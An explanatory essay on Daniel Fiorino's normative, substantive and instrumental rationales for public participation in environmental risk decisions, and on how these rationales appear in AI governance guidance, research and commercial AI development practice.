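# Fiorino's normative, substantive and instrumental rationales for public participation in AI governance

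## What did Fiorino argue in 1990?

Public participation is any arrangement through which people who are neither officials nor technical experts can influence a decision. In 1990 Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), published *Citizen Participation and Environmental Risk*, which gave three arguments for involving the lay public in decisions about hazards such as toxic emissions and waste sites. The normative rationale is that people are entitled to a say in decisions that affect them, whatever the effect on the result. The substantive rationale is that lay knowledge and values improve the decision. The instrumental rationale is that participation makes people see a decision as more legitimate, which makes it easier to carry out. Writers on AI use these arguments because AI has revived the dispute over the public's role. American public agencies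 now meet organised resistance to data centres and policing algorithms, and *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) criticises participation that records people's views without letting them limit what the agencies do.

### Risk regulation in the 1980s

Fiorino argued against the technocratic approach, which leaves technical policy questions to experts and their formal methods. Two such methods shaped American environmental regulation in the 1980s. Risk assessment estimates how likely a hazard is to do harm and how much, often as a number of expected deaths or illnesses. In cost-benefit analysis, analysts put the effects of each policy option on one scale, usually money, and recommend the option with the largest net benefit. In February 1981 the Reagan administration made net benefit the preferred basis for health and environmental standards. Two years later the National Research Council, which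 advises the federal government on science, argued for keeping risk assessment as separate as possible from risk management, which is deciding what to do about a risk. In *Inserting the Public into Science*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas (2005) writes that experts did the assessment and citizens came in at the management stage.

A copper smelter near Tacoma, Washington, shows how much such methods left open. Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989) recounts that EPA expected the plant's arsenic emissions to cause about four new cases of lung cancer a year. The best available control equipment would reduce that to about one, but a rule requiring it would close the plant, and the local economy depended on the plant. An estimate of cancer cases cannot settle whether preventing three of them a year justifies the harm to the local economy.

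In other cases, the formal methods did not even calm the disputes. Local opposition stalled plans for hazardous waste sites, and lawsuits and disagreements over the analysis delayed standards for toxic chemicals. Calling in more experts could make the disputes worse. Dorothy Nelkin, whose work Fiorino reviewed, studied conflicts over a nuclear power plant in upstate New York and a new runway at Boston's Logan airport, and found that people trusted the experts who supported their own position.

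Research on risk perception offered part of an explanation. Experts multiplied the probability of a harm by its size, while lay people also considered who had imposed the hazard, who profited from it, whether they could control it, whether it might become a catastrophe and whether it would affect later generations. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, and experts did not expect it to cause any cancers, yet it could still have large social consequences as a signal of what might go wrong. Rayner and Cantor, whom Fiorino discussed, proposed replacing the question "How safe is safe enough?" with "How fair is safe enough?" *Public participation in hazard management* (1991), a paper on American citizen panels, similarly describes professionals as judging risks by expected losses per unit of time, while the public cared more about long-term effects, unfair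 siting, lack of personal control and how fast technology was entering their surroundings.

### Two articles of 1989

In *Technical and Democratic Values in Risk Analysis*, Fiorino (1989) concluded that lay judgments of risk are "not inferior, but different, and arguably richer". His example was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. It poses a greater risk than a hazardous waste facility in the neighbourhood, both to the individual and in total, but people worry more about the facility. Fiorino argued that they apply different criteria, which he called the democratic model of risk. On this model, a risk is worse if it disrupts a community, if an unacceptable procedure produced it, if its burdens fall unfairly or if the community cannot control it. The model also includes two questions about the institution in charge. "Can we trust them?" concerns its competence,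 and "Should we trust them?" concerns its legitimacy, meaning its right to decide.

The radon example is better evidence that lay judgments of risk are different than that they are richer. Somebody chooses to put a waste facility in a neighbourhood and earns money from it, whereas nobody chooses where radon comes up. People who consider fairness and control will rate the two hazards differently, however many deaths each causes. But some of the calm about radon may be a mistake. In his other article of the same year, which also used waste sites and radon as an illustration, Fiorino reported that people screen out familiar, low-frequency dangers with thoughts such as "It can't happen to me", and that they do this less when outsiders impose the hazard. He called the habit a rational way of coping with modern life, but a household with a high radon level still runs the higher risk.

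The other article, *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, is mostly about institutions. Fiorino described a "participatory dilemma" in which Americans expect to influence public decisions, but their institutions give them few ways to do so, and the growing reliance on science leaves them even fewer.

Fiorino accepted that American administration was already among the most open in the democratic world. Congress had enacted about sixty percent of the participation provisions in federal law during the 1970s alone. But he argued that this was the wrong kind of participation. Environmental statutes and favourable court rulings had given new groups a way in, but mainly through organised interest groups that could afford staff and lawyers. Citizens joined these groups, whose professionals participated for them, and litigation replaced discussion. He cited North Carolina's water-quality planning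 programme, which used seventeen participatory methods, from newsletters and slide shows to "goal-setting workshops". More than half of the participants represented an organised interest group, and participants overall had above-average socioeconomic status.

This also made participation politically fragile. Reagan administration officials came to equate supporting the programmes with supporting their opponents, and they cut the funding after 1981.

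Fiorino drew an alternative from work on deliberation and from democratic theory. Deliberation is discussion in which participants weigh reasons and evidence and may change their minds. In this work, Robert Reich had argued that administrators acted either as referees between interest groups or as analysts seeking the largest net benefit, and that in both roles they took people's preferences as given. Neither role allowed the public to work out what it wanted. Among democratic theorists, Dennis Thompson assumed that citizens are the best judges of their own interests and can improve their judgment. Carole Pateman argued that people learn to participate by participating, so a public that seems ignorant or bored may lack institutions in which to practise.

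Fiorino's evidence for this last point was thin. He cited a comparison of voter turnout in nineteen industrial democracies, in which institutions and electoral laws, rather than culture, explained the differences. But voting takes little time, so turnout figures are little evidence of whether people would spend several days on arsenic standards.

### The three arguments

Fiorino's 1990 article organized this material into normative, substantive and instrumental rationales for public participation. Webler and Tuler (1998), in *How To Do Environmental Decision Making*, credit the three rationales to *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, which contains the premises but does not group them this way. Douglas cites the 1990 article, as does the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, an influential 1996 report on how agencies should describe risks.

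The normative argument is that the technocratic approach is at odds with democracy. Its premises are clearest in the earlier work. One is that risk decisions involve value choices, as the decision about the Tacoma smelter did. Fiorino pointed out that values already enter when analysts design a study and choose its assumptions. Another premise, taken from Thompson, is that citizens are the best judges of their own interests. An expert may try to persuade people that they have misunderstood what is good for them, but may not overrule them on that ground. People who live with a risk are therefore entitled to a say in it, even if their participation improves nothing.

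The main objection to this argument is that representative government arguably gives the public a say already, since citizens elect the legislators who pass the environmental laws that an agency applies. Fiorino answered that as government grows, it hands more decisions to unelected officials, who rely on specialists whose work few outsiders can check. Elections still matter, but they affect the decision about the smelter only indirectly. This is a good reason to think that elections give citizens too little control, but a weaker reason to think that the remedy must be direct participation, since a legislature could also supervise its agencies more closely.

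The substantive argument is that lay judgment about risk is sound and that decisions improve when they draw on it. This can be true because lay people know facts that experts lack, or because they weigh consequences that a count of expected deaths omits, such as the unfairness of a site. As an example of the first, the National Academies cite knowledge of local conditions, which residents can use to check whether the assumptions in a technical analysis are reasonable. Webler and Tuler restate the argument purely in terms of knowledge. Fiorino's 1989 articles rely much more on values, though he did mention the residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, who brought evidence about disease and waste to the experts. A sceptic can test a claim about local facts, but whether a decision that gives more weight to fairness is better depends on how much fairness ought to count, which was in dispute from the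 start.

The instrumental argument is that participation makes decisions, and those who make them, more legitimate. Legitimacy here means people's belief that the decider has the right to decide. The argument assumes that citizens who feel shut out will obstruct, and the stalled waste sites gave this some support. Surveys did too. When Wyoming residents considered accepting a waste facility, they cared more about good information and a chance to participate than about compensation, and a study of five Massachusetts towns suggested the same. However, answering survey questions about proposals is not the same as consenting to a real facility nearby.

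Later writers disagree on whether the instrumental argument also promises better results. In *Rationales for public participation in environmental policy and governance*, Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues define it as the claim that effective participation makes decisions more legitimate and improves results. The National Academies put more rational decisions under the substantive rationale and leave only legitimacy to the instrumental one. For Douglas, the instrumental test is only whether participation has made the final decision more acceptable in practice. The version that includes better results may well be Fiorino's own, since Wesselink and colleagues start from his article, but they also draw on later work by Andy Stirling, so their wording does not prove it. The two versions are compatible if "results" means what happens after the decision, because a mediocre standard that everyone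 obeys can protect more people than an excellent one held up in court for ten years.

Fiorino was wary of relying on the instrumental argument. In the 1970s the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other public works, ran open planning programmes, expecting that participants would come to support its projects. They rated the process highly but still disagreed with the projects, and the Corps then lost much of its interest in open planning. Sweden's government was similarly disappointed by its study circles on nuclear power. An agency that values participation only for the support it brings has no reason to continue without that support, so Fiorino wanted participation to rest on democratic values as well.

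### Four criteria and five mechanisms

Fiorino also asked in 1990 which procedures would actually give the lay public a part. He examined public hearings, initiatives, public surveys, negotiated rule making and citizen review panels. He judged them by four democratic criteria, which he had worked out in 1989 as parts of a "participatory ideal". He did not expect any real procedure to meet the ideal in full.

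The first criterion is that amateurs take part directly rather than through a lobbyist or an elected representative. An ordinary citizen on a commission that recommends criteria for siting a waste facility would qualify. Second, citizens should share in the decision, either by making policy themselves or by settling it jointly with officials. Third, they should be able to talk face to face over some period of time, so that they can persuade and be persuaded. Fourth, they should have some equality with officials and experts. Here Fiorino asked whether participants can define the issues, dispute the evidence and influence the agenda. He also asked whether they deal with an official who has the power to decide or with staff who can only carry messages, and whether they can gather and assess technical information for themselves. He added that heavy use of formal models undermines equality, because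 people without training cannot challenge the models.

Fiorino rated public hearings poorly. Any amateur may attend one, but he thought attendees were unlikely to have real influence. Hearings usually come late, when the agency already has a proposal and mainly wants to know who will oppose it.

EPA tried something more ambitious with the Tacoma smelter. In the summer of 1983 it held three public workshops, where its staff explained the health risks and then led smaller discussion groups. Participants seemed to listen to one another. Residents of Vashon Island, who breathed the emissions but did not depend on the plant for work, grew more sympathetic to those in Tacoma who did. But the residents had no share in the authority to decide, and a survey found that even after the workshops, participants were not especially well informed about the risk assessment. The smelter closed in 1985 for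 economic reasons, so nobody learned whether the workshops would have led to a better or more widely accepted decision.

Initiatives let voters propose a law and decide on it by ballot. They seem to do well on two of the four criteria, since amateurs take part directly and their vote can bind the government, but poorly on the other two, since the procedure doesn't require voters to discuss the matter or give them a chance to question an expert. Harvey Brooks, another of the writers Fiorino reviewed in 1989, rejected popular referenda on similar grounds. He wanted lay representatives to immerse themselves in the issue, with access to experts and some protection from lobbying. Surveys reach people who would never go to a hearing, but they give participants less power than initiatives do, because the agency writes the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Beierle (1998), in *Public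 Participation in Environmental Decisions*, classes surveys as one-way flows of information.

Negotiated rule making, also called regulatory negotiation, brings representatives of the affected interests together to agree on a draft regulation. EPA takes part as one of the parties and, like any other, can block agreement or walk out. If the committee reaches consensus, the agency publishes the text as its proposed rule, so long as the law allows it. EPA had completed seven of these negotiations by 1989. Most participants rated them highly as a place to discuss the issues, and Fiorino found that equal access to information and the need for consensus put the parties on a fairly equal footing. But the procedure lacks amateurs, since participants are typically professionals who speak for organised groups, which was his original complaint about American participation.

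Citizens panels came closest to the ideal. Organisers choose members of the public by stratified random sampling, drawing them at random from each of several groups in the population. A steering committee representing a cross-section of the interests involved picks the expert witnesses, so that the panel hears more than one side. The panel spends two or more days on testimony, questions and debate, then makes a recommendation. In 1984 five regional panels in Minnesota considered how farming affects water quality, and three members of each joined a statewide panel that reported to the legislature.

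Even a randomly chosen panel would have only a small share in the decision. Fiorino thought it neither legally possible nor desirable to give such a panel the power to decide. He suggested instead that a senior official join its discussions, which would give the members access and perhaps influence. Participants in negotiated rule making had more power over the text of a rule than panel members would, but they were typically professionals.

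The ranking also depends on a view of democracy that not everyone shares. Beierle points out that someone who trusts elected representatives and their administrators to identify the common good may prefer a survey, since it shows what people want without opening the decision to self-interested manoeuvring. Someone who sees politics as bargaining between groups may prefer mediation. Fiorino's criteria come from theorists who value direct participation, which helps explain why citizens panels do well on them.

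Douglas raises an objection that is hard to dismiss on Fiorino's own premises. If values enter a risk assessment when analysts choose their methods and assumptions, a panel that meets after the analysis is complete is too late to influence those choices, however well its members deliberate. She proposes that citizens help direct the technical studies. Regulators cannot really share the final decision because they answer to legislatures, but they can let citizens make binding choices about how to frame the problem in a study and which uncertainties to tolerate.

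## How do the three rationales differ, and what would show that each is right?

Whether citizens should join before the technical analysis, as Douglas proposed, or afterward depends on why an agency wants them to take part. Fiorino's three rationales rest on different claims, and an exercise that succeeds on one can fail on another. Advocates often offer the three together, as though one well-run exercise could satisfy them all.

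The differences affect the design of participation from the start. The table adapts a comparison by Wesselink and colleagues of whom each rationale would include and when. The last column follows from their definitions.

| Rationale | Whom to invite | When | How much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative | Everyone with a stake | At every stage and on every issue | Real influence, including on the goals |
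| Substantive | People who know something the experts don't | Whenever they can add something of substance | Enough to change the goals if new information calls for it |
| Instrumental | People who could block the decision or whose help it needs | When it makes the decision easier to carry out | A say in the details, with the goals already fixed |

The normative rationale requires an agency to invite even a resident who has nothing new to tell it and no means of obstructing it, while the other two give it no reason to. The instrumental rationale readily justifies including a landowner who threatens to sue. A German consultant told Wesselink and colleagues that agencies take seriously those environmental groups that can credibly threaten legal action. Saguin and Cashore (2022) note in *Two logics of participation in policy design* that it remains contested how to design participation that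 is both a legitimate forum and a good way to solve problems.

### What would count as evidence?

The instrumental claim is the easiest to test. It is that participation makes people accept a decision more readily or obstruct it less. If this is right, decisions made with participation should lead to fewer lawsuits, less opposition and better compliance than comparable decisions made without it. If they meet just as much resistance, the claim is wrong for decisions of that kind.

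*The Effects of Public Participation*, a chapter of a 2008 National Academies review, describes an experiment by Arvai that supports the instrumental claim. Arvai surveyed 378 people about NASA's decision to use a nuclear generator in space exploration and gave them all the same information about its risks and benefits. Some read that the decision was based on expert knowledge, and others that it was based equally on expert knowledge and active public participation. The second group supported the decision significantly more, although both groups ranked the risks similarly. This result makes it harder to defend participation on instrumental grounds alone, because none of the 378 had taken part, and believing that other people had was enough to raise support. An agency that cared only about acceptance could save money by announcing participation without holding any, if nobody found out.

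The substantive claim is harder to test, because it compares the actual decision with the one experts would have made alone. The comparison also needs a standard of quality other than participants' satisfaction, since people who enjoyed a process tend to rate its results highly too. The claim fails if participants add nothing that officials did not already know, or if their contributions make the decision worse. Evaluators can check a factual contribution, such as where smoke from a plant settles, by taking measurements. For a value judgment, they can at least find out whether people who did not take part share it, for instance by giving a separate sample of those affected the same briefing and asking what they would choose. A critic may still think that those people want the wrong thing.

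On the normative rationale, a participation exercise succeeds if the people affected had a fair chance to influence the decision. Facts about who was admitted, whether the decision was still open, and what officials did with the advice help show whether people had that chance. But evidence about outcomes cannot settle whether they were entitled to that chance. If economists showed that countries grow faster when only graduates vote, few people would give up universal suffrage. Good outcomes would not establish an entitlement either, since a consultant may improve every decision an agency makes without having any right to be consulted.

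Outcomes still matter in two ways. A right can be overridden if respecting it causes too many deaths or is too expensive, and only evidence can show those effects. One of Fiorino's premises, that citizens are the best judges of their own interests, is also partly a factual claim, and it would be weaker if participants regularly chose policies they later regretted.

A critic can also accept the entitlement but doubt that it calls for direct participation. *Practice*, another chapter of the National Academies' 2008 review, also draws this distinction. Research can investigate how much influence elections and legislative oversight already give people, but it can't settle how much is enough.

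### Sweden and Massachusetts

The Swedish government tried an instrumental idea on a national scale. It proposed to expand nuclear power and assumed that a better-informed public would agree. At its invitation, major social and political institutions organised about 10,000 study circles on energy, which ran for about a year from late 1973 and had an estimated 80,000 participants. Fiorino recounts that an official evaluation in autumn 1974 found very slight differences in attitudes to nuclear power between participants and non-participants. Public understanding did not noticeably improve, and many participants ended up more confused. But surveys after four later public hearings found a modest shift towards the government's policies.

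The circles are good evidence against the belief that information produces agreement. They are weaker evidence about participation that gives people influence, because the government saw them mainly as a way to spread awareness. It had hoped to reach blue-collar workers and others who had not been active on the issue, but most who came were well educated and politically active, and may already have had firm opinions. They were also volunteers, so they may have differed from non-participants before the circles began. A person who learns that experts disagree might reasonably become less certain, so confusion isn't always a bad sign. But if participants had become confused mainly for this reason, the evaluation should have found some improvement in their understanding.

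Massachusetts required the developer of a hazardous waste facility to reach a negotiated or arbitrated settlement with the host community, and compensation was a key part of it, according to a National Academies account of waste siting. Yet the survey of five Massachusetts towns that Fiorino cited found that offers of compensation had almost no effect on willingness to accept a facility. The proposal that changed attitudes most would have let local officials and citizens carry out regular safety inspections. In another study Fiorino cited, by Elliott, a community safety board with substantial authority also helped a waste site gain acceptance.

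These results fit the instrumental rationale, provided that participation includes some control. But residents may have expected inspections to make the site safer, and might have welcomed equally strict inspections by anybody. A survey could test this by offering some respondents inspections by local people and others the same inspections by outside experts. If respondents preferred local inspectors because they expected them to catch more faults, their reason would be substantive.

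### How later writers changed the rationales

*Deliberation*, a chapter of the National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996), moved participation to an earlier stage. The Council wanted deliberation at every step that informs a decision, including the choice of which harms to study. It did not want unlimited participation everywhere, but it thought agencies should start by asking how to involve people in a given step rather than whether to.

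Two nuclear sites show why the earlier stage matters. Assessments of a planned waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, covered health but did not address the possible effects on the local economy or many Nevadans' sense that it was unfair to single out a state with no nuclear power plants. At the Hanford weapons site in Washington State, a broad working group discussed the clean-up early enough to influence the analysis and called for different studies depending on whether people would later farm the land.

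The Council put most emphasis on the substantive rationale. It mainly wanted to improve the knowledge behind decisions, whereas Fiorino wanted citizens to share in making them. It also dropped his insistence that participants be amateurs. Its deliberation could bring together scientists, officials and representatives of organised interests, so long as the important knowledge and perspectives were represented. The Council admitted that there was little systematic knowledge about what worked, that a better account of a risk need not lead to a better decision, and that people who gain from delay could exploit calls for more deliberation.

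Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, redefined the three rationales. *"Opening up" and "closing down"* (Stirling 2008) distinguished normative, instrumental and substantive reasons for appraising a technology, and *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling 2012) explains the difference most plainly. Participation is instrumental when a sponsor already favours an outcome and wants trust or acceptance for it, and substantive when it helps to find better outcomes. Normative reasons concern the process itself, such as its openness and accountability.

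Fiorino's instrumental rationale concerned an effect on the public, which even an agency with an open mind could hope for, but Stirling made the rationale depend on the sponsor's intention. The same workshop can therefore be instrumental or substantive, depending on what the sponsor would do if the participants objected to the whole plan. Expert analysis can raise the same suspicion, since a ministry can commission a cost-benefit study to justify a dam it has already decided to build.

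Stirling also objected to pressing participants for a single verdict. People who argue about genetically modified crops often disagree about what counts as harm. Some worry about health or ecology, others about farmers' livelihoods or corporate control of seeds. A panel that had to agree would hide this disagreement. Stirling would prefer the panel to describe the alternatives and the priorities that favour each, and leave the choice to open political debate. Stirling, Leach and colleagues (2007), in *Empowering Designs*, call this opening up the outputs of an appraisal, as distinct from broadening its inputs. A panel can hear many kinds of witnesses and still close the debate down by issuing one recommendation, as the panels Fiorino favoured did. But officials can ignore a description of alternatives more easily than a clear recommendation, or pick from it the option they wanted all along,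 so participants may lose influence, which matters on the normative rationale.

Wesselink and colleagues interviewed 43 professionals in eleven European countries who worked on EU water and wildlife policy, and sorted their statements about participation by rationale. Forty respondents gave instrumental reasons, three substantive and two normative, and some gave more than one kind. Seven described agencies organising participation only because the rules require it, a fourth rationale that Wesselink and colleagues call legalistic. One German official described such participation as a formality in which "people can have their say and then they are forgotten".

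Unlike Fiorino's three rationales, which are reasons to think participation worthwhile, the legalistic rationale explains why an agency carries it out when it sees no such reason. An earlier study of English highway authorities counted central government requirements as an instrumental motive. Wesselink and colleagues separated the legalistic rationale from the instrumental one because an agency that merely complies isn't looking for support, so it is unlikely to use the results.

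The count of forty needs some care because Germans were heavily represented and Wesselink and colleagues did not claim a representative sample. The count also depends on Stirling's definitions. One German official said that stakeholders (people or groups with an interest in the decision) bring new elements to an assessment. Wesselink and colleagues classed the remark as instrumental because the policy's goal was already fixed. On Fiorino's definition it looks substantive, since outside knowledge was improving the decision. The officials also had little room for other reasons, because the EU directives set the goals before anyone was invited, and official guidance on the water directive described participation as "not an objective in itself".

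### The 2008 review

EPA, the Department of Energy and the Food and Drug Administration asked the National Research Council whether, and under what conditions, participation achieves what people want from it. The Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) concluded that participation, when agencies do it well, improves the quality of their decisions and increases their legitimacy in the eyes of those affected. The Council also looked for gains in capacity, such as the knowledge and motivation to take part again.

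Some of the better evidence on capacity comes from deliberative polls. Organisers interview a random sample of people before and after giving them balanced briefings, small-group discussions and a chance to question experts. Participants learned facts about the issue, and those who learned most changed their opinions most. They did not reach consensus, but they were more likely to vote afterwards. The contrast with the Swedish circles suggests that balance and careful organisation matter, though the polls and circles also differed in many other ways.

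Evidence on the decisions themselves is less direct. Langbein compared eight regulations that EPA had negotiated with the affected interests and six that it had made conventionally. The 152 participants she questioned rated the negotiated rules higher on 13 of 15 points, including the quality of the scientific analysis, but lawsuits were just as frequent afterwards. In a comparison of estuaries, people in 20 with a federal programme of participatory planning reported more trust and fairness than people in 10 without it, but the programme's estuaries did worse on a measure of participants' actual cooperation. The programme may have attracted the harder cases. Even so, both studies support the instrumental rationale better on attitudes than on the behaviour needed to carry out a decision.

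In the largest comparison, which covered 239 cases, Beierle and Cayford rated fewer than a quarter of the public meetings and hearings as highly successful, compared with more than 90 percent of the negotiations and mediations. But they noted that intensive processes sometimes reached agreement by leaving out participants or ignoring issues. The people who took part in such a process can think it excellent even if it does badly on the normative rationale.

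The reviewers found no single best format. Success was more likely when a process included the full range of interested and affected parties, involved them in defining the problem and designing the process, was transparent, and encouraged good-faith communication. The agency also needed a "commitment to use the process to inform their actions", a phrase FAS's *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking* quotes from the review. Much of what Wesselink and colleagues' respondents described does not meet these conditions.

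There are reasons to doubt the favourable average. Few studies were experiments, many relied on participants' own ratings, and the National Academies warned that researchers who like participation may be more likely to study it. They also found that participation sometimes produced worse results than a less participatory process would have. The conditions also risk making the conclusion circular, because it could never be false if "done well" meant whatever worked. The reviewers partly avoided this by naming features, such as transparency, that an observer can check before the result is known.

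### An invented example: the city panel

Suppose a city is considering an AI tool that flags benefit claims for fraud checks. The city draws 24 residents by lot and adds six benefit claimants, because a lottery alone would probably pick few of them. Over two weekends, the panel questions the vendor and the city's caseworkers. It learns that the tool treats frequent changes of address as a warning sign, and the claimants point out that honest people in temporary housing also move often. The panel advises the city not to buy the tool.

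Under the instrumental rationale, whether the panel succeeded depends on what the city wanted from it. If the city held the panel to win support for the purchase, it failed, and following the advice means giving up that aim. If the city wanted residents to trust the benefits office, following the advice will probably help, while ignoring it could damage trust more than never having asked. Comparing complaints and appeals over the next year with those in a similar city would give some idea of the effect on trust.

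On the substantive rationale, the exercise's value depends on whether the panel was right. The city could run the tool on old claims it has already investigated and count how many honest claimants in temporary housing it flags. If there are many, the panel found a serious flaw, and following its advice improved the decision. If there are few, and the tool finds fraud that caseworkers missed, following the advice may have made the decision worse. If the city ignores the panel, the exercise improves nothing, though later failures that prove the panel right would still be evidence that lay judgment was sound. As a middle course, the city could reject the advice but make the vendor remove address changes from the tool.

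The test results matter much less under the normative rationale. If the city follows the advice, the exercise succeeds as long as the panel influenced the decision, which it did not if the council had already dropped the purchase to save money. If the city rejects the advice, the exercise can still succeed, provided the advice could have changed the decision and the council answered it in public. The right to a say doesn't guarantee a particular outcome, and an elected council may have good reasons to disagree. Fiorino's stricter criterion requires a shared decision, so even a well-argued refusal falls short of it. If the city had signed the contract before the panel met, the exercise was participation-washing, meaning that the city presented it as participation although it gave people little or no influence.

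An official with only a legalistic motive would consider the exercise a success once the panel had met. Stirling would object to an earlier step, the city's choice to ask only whether to buy one tool. If the city had asked how to reduce wrong payments, the panel could have compared the tool with random checks, or with clearer forms that prevent honest mistakes.

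## Which of the rationales are used to justify public participation in AI governance?

AI governance means the laws, policies and internal practices that control how organisations build and use AI. It is unclear how much Fiorino's article has directly influenced it. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025) gives five theoretical reasons for involving the people whom AI systems affect, but none of its more than 300 footnotes cites Fiorino. It draws instead on democratic theory, scholarship on race, privacy law, design research and the theory of regulation. Reasoning that resembles Fiorino's is therefore not evidence of his influence. Sorting other writers' reasons under his three rationales is an interpretation, and those writers might sort them differently.

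### "Instrumentalist" can mean substantive

The vocabulary has also shifted. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine traditions of participation, from user-centred design to deliberation theory, and found two broad motives. The normative motive, which is close to Fiorino's, is that including the people a technology may affect is the right thing to do. The "instrumentalist" motive is that participation leads to better outcomes. These include systems that better reflect people's values and needs, which Fiorino would have called substantive; more legitimacy for the designers, which he would also have called instrumental; and more profit, which he did not discuss.

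Motives for participation can reasonably be divided into valuing it for itself and valuing it for its effects. Fiorino's substantive and instrumental rationales both value it for its effects, so both are instrumental in the ordinary sense. But this division groups a hospital that consults patients so that its software will misdiagnose fewer of them with one that consults them so that they will stop complaining. Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes they group together may conflict. Readers who see "instrumental" in writing about AI therefore have to check what the participation is supposed to achieve.

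### Research and national strategies up to 2023

A 2023 scoping review of 64 empirical studies on the public's views of AI ethics recorded why researchers had sought those views. The most common motive, in 33 studies, was innovation, which meant using the public's knowledge to improve AI. This is close to the substantive rationale. Legitimation, in 29 studies, meant winning trust and acceptance for AI, which is instrumental.

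Normative motives were less common. Eleven studies aimed at democratization, meaning helping citizens participate competently in society and in decisions about AI, and five aimed at politicization, meaning addressing past injustice and exclusion. Since a study could have several motives, at most 16 of the 64 had either of these. Education (13 studies) and inspiration (9), which meant raising interest in AI, fit none of the three rationales because they aim to inform or interest the public, regardless of any effect on decisions. However, education resembles the gains in capacity that the National Research Council looked for in 2008.

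These were reasons for studying people's opinions rather than for giving people influence. Many of the studies were online surveys, which can collect useful knowledge or show a ministry how to win acceptance. A researcher who thinks people are entitled to a say has less reason to settle for a survey, so the count may understate how common normative reasons were among advocates of participation. The innovation category was also broad, since it included asking what kind of AI people want as a society.

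Governments were vague about the public's role in the same period. A 2022 content analysis of sixteen national AI strategies found that they often praised public engagement but gave few specific ways to carry it out. The strategies mostly cast citizens as beneficiaries and users of AI, or as workers in need of training. *Missing Persons*, a 2023 study, examined whether 68 countries and the European Union had consulted their citizens while writing such strategies. It concluded that policymakers were missing an opportunity to build trust in AI by not involving a broader cross-section of the public. This criticism is instrumental because it depends on consultation building trust, rather than objecting to the public's absence in itself.

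### Five benefits in official guidance

More recent guidance gives normative reasons much more often. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations to find out why they recommend involving stakeholders. Eleven of the organisations were multi-stakeholder bodies such as the Partnership on AI, eight were intergovernmental, six governmental and four from civil society. The researchers left out company guidance so they could compare the documents with commercial practice. They found five expected benefits. In the table, the benefits and counts are theirs, and the last two columns apply Fiorino's rationales.

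| Expected benefit | Organisations (of 29) | Nearest rationale | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing decision power | 26 | Normative | Good, with a substantive element |
| Understanding the social and technical context | 26 | Substantive | Good |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Substantive | Good |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Instrumental | Partial |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | None | Poor |

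The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of AI principles, illustrates the benefit of rebalancing power. It calls for citizens to deliberate on the objectives and limits of AI systems because the systems have "a significant impact on the life of citizens". This is an argument from entitlement, but Kallina and colleagues also connect the benefit with the narrow range of experience among AI developers, few of whom are women or Black. Hiring developers with more varied experience could partly remedy that problem without public participation.

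Understanding the context and anticipating risks are substantive benefits, since outsiders contribute knowledge that developers lack. Clinic staff, for example, could point out that a machine-learning system does not suit clinicians' needs or existing procedures. One study that Kallina and colleagues cite found that this mismatch caused most of the problems with such systems in clinics.

The benefit of public understanding and trust fits the instrumental rationale only in part. One of the documents, from the research institute Data & Society, makes the instrumental claim directly: "people trust processes they understand and influence." But the benefit also includes a more accurate idea of what AI can do. People who learn that a system makes frequent mistakes ought to trust it less, which does not help an organisation that wants only support.

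Scrutiny fits Fiorino's rationales least well. The organisations had in mind independent audits, feedback after release and ways for people to report harm and trigger an investigation. Fiorino's rationales concern taking part in a decision, whereas an audit checks a decision that somebody else made. Scrutiny can have a substantive benefit if it leads to repairs, and it can be defended normatively as a right to hold the powerful to account. But neither rationale captures the main argument for scrutiny, which is that an organisation may have reasons to hide its faults.

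As many organisations mentioned rebalancing power, a normative reason, as mentioned understanding the context. Wesselink and colleagues rarely heard normative reasons from environmental professionals, but this contrast is weak evidence of anything specific to AI. Those professionals were describing their own work, while the organisations were writing guidance for other people, which makes it easier to endorse a principle.

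### What AI developers want from participation

To compare the guidance with practice, Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who develop AI commercially and interviewed ten of them. They asked most questions about one particular system, so that respondents would report what they had done rather than what they approved of.

Respondents involved stakeholders mainly for commercial reasons: to understand their needs (58 percent) or concerns (52 percent), to make the system easier to use (48 percent) or to meet customers' expectations (41 percent). Only 14 percent wanted to increase public trust, and 11 percent wanted to give agency to the people affected. Legal requirements motivated 28 percent, who on average ranked them as their second most important reason. This motive matches the legalistic rationale that Wesselink and colleagues found among European officials.

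Learning what users need resembles the substantive rationale, because outsiders' knowledge improves the product. But the company judges improvement largely by whether customers buy the product, and that determines whose knowledge it values. While 32 percent of respondents said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11 percent had involved any such people. Similarly, 28 percent said their system affected the general public, but only 4 percent had involved members of the public. Respondents who expected their system to affect one of these groups were not significantly more likely to involve that group. Fiorino wrote about a public agency, which is supposed to serve everyone its decisions affect, so he did not need a separate commercial rationale.

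Participation also came late. The most common methods were testing a prototype (42 percent) and testing usability (41 percent), both of which require a system that already exists in some form. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with its intended users or others it would affect. Nearly all said their own management or a client's had set them. Eight said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, and described management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

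Kallina and colleagues concluded that current practice does very little to rebalance power or improve public understanding and trust. It does more to help with understanding context and anticipating risks, but mainly for commercially important stakeholders. The sample was mostly male and British, and people interested in stakeholder involvement were probably more likely to answer. If so, practice elsewhere may be even further from the guidance.

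The aims of academic projects are closer to the normative rationale than their methods are. Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 papers that described their approach as participatory AI, and interviewed 12 researchers who had written some of them. The researchers often wanted to give participants power but lacked the time or money. Most projects consulted people only on particular details of a system and did not let them make the important design decisions.

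### Five reasons behind the new laws

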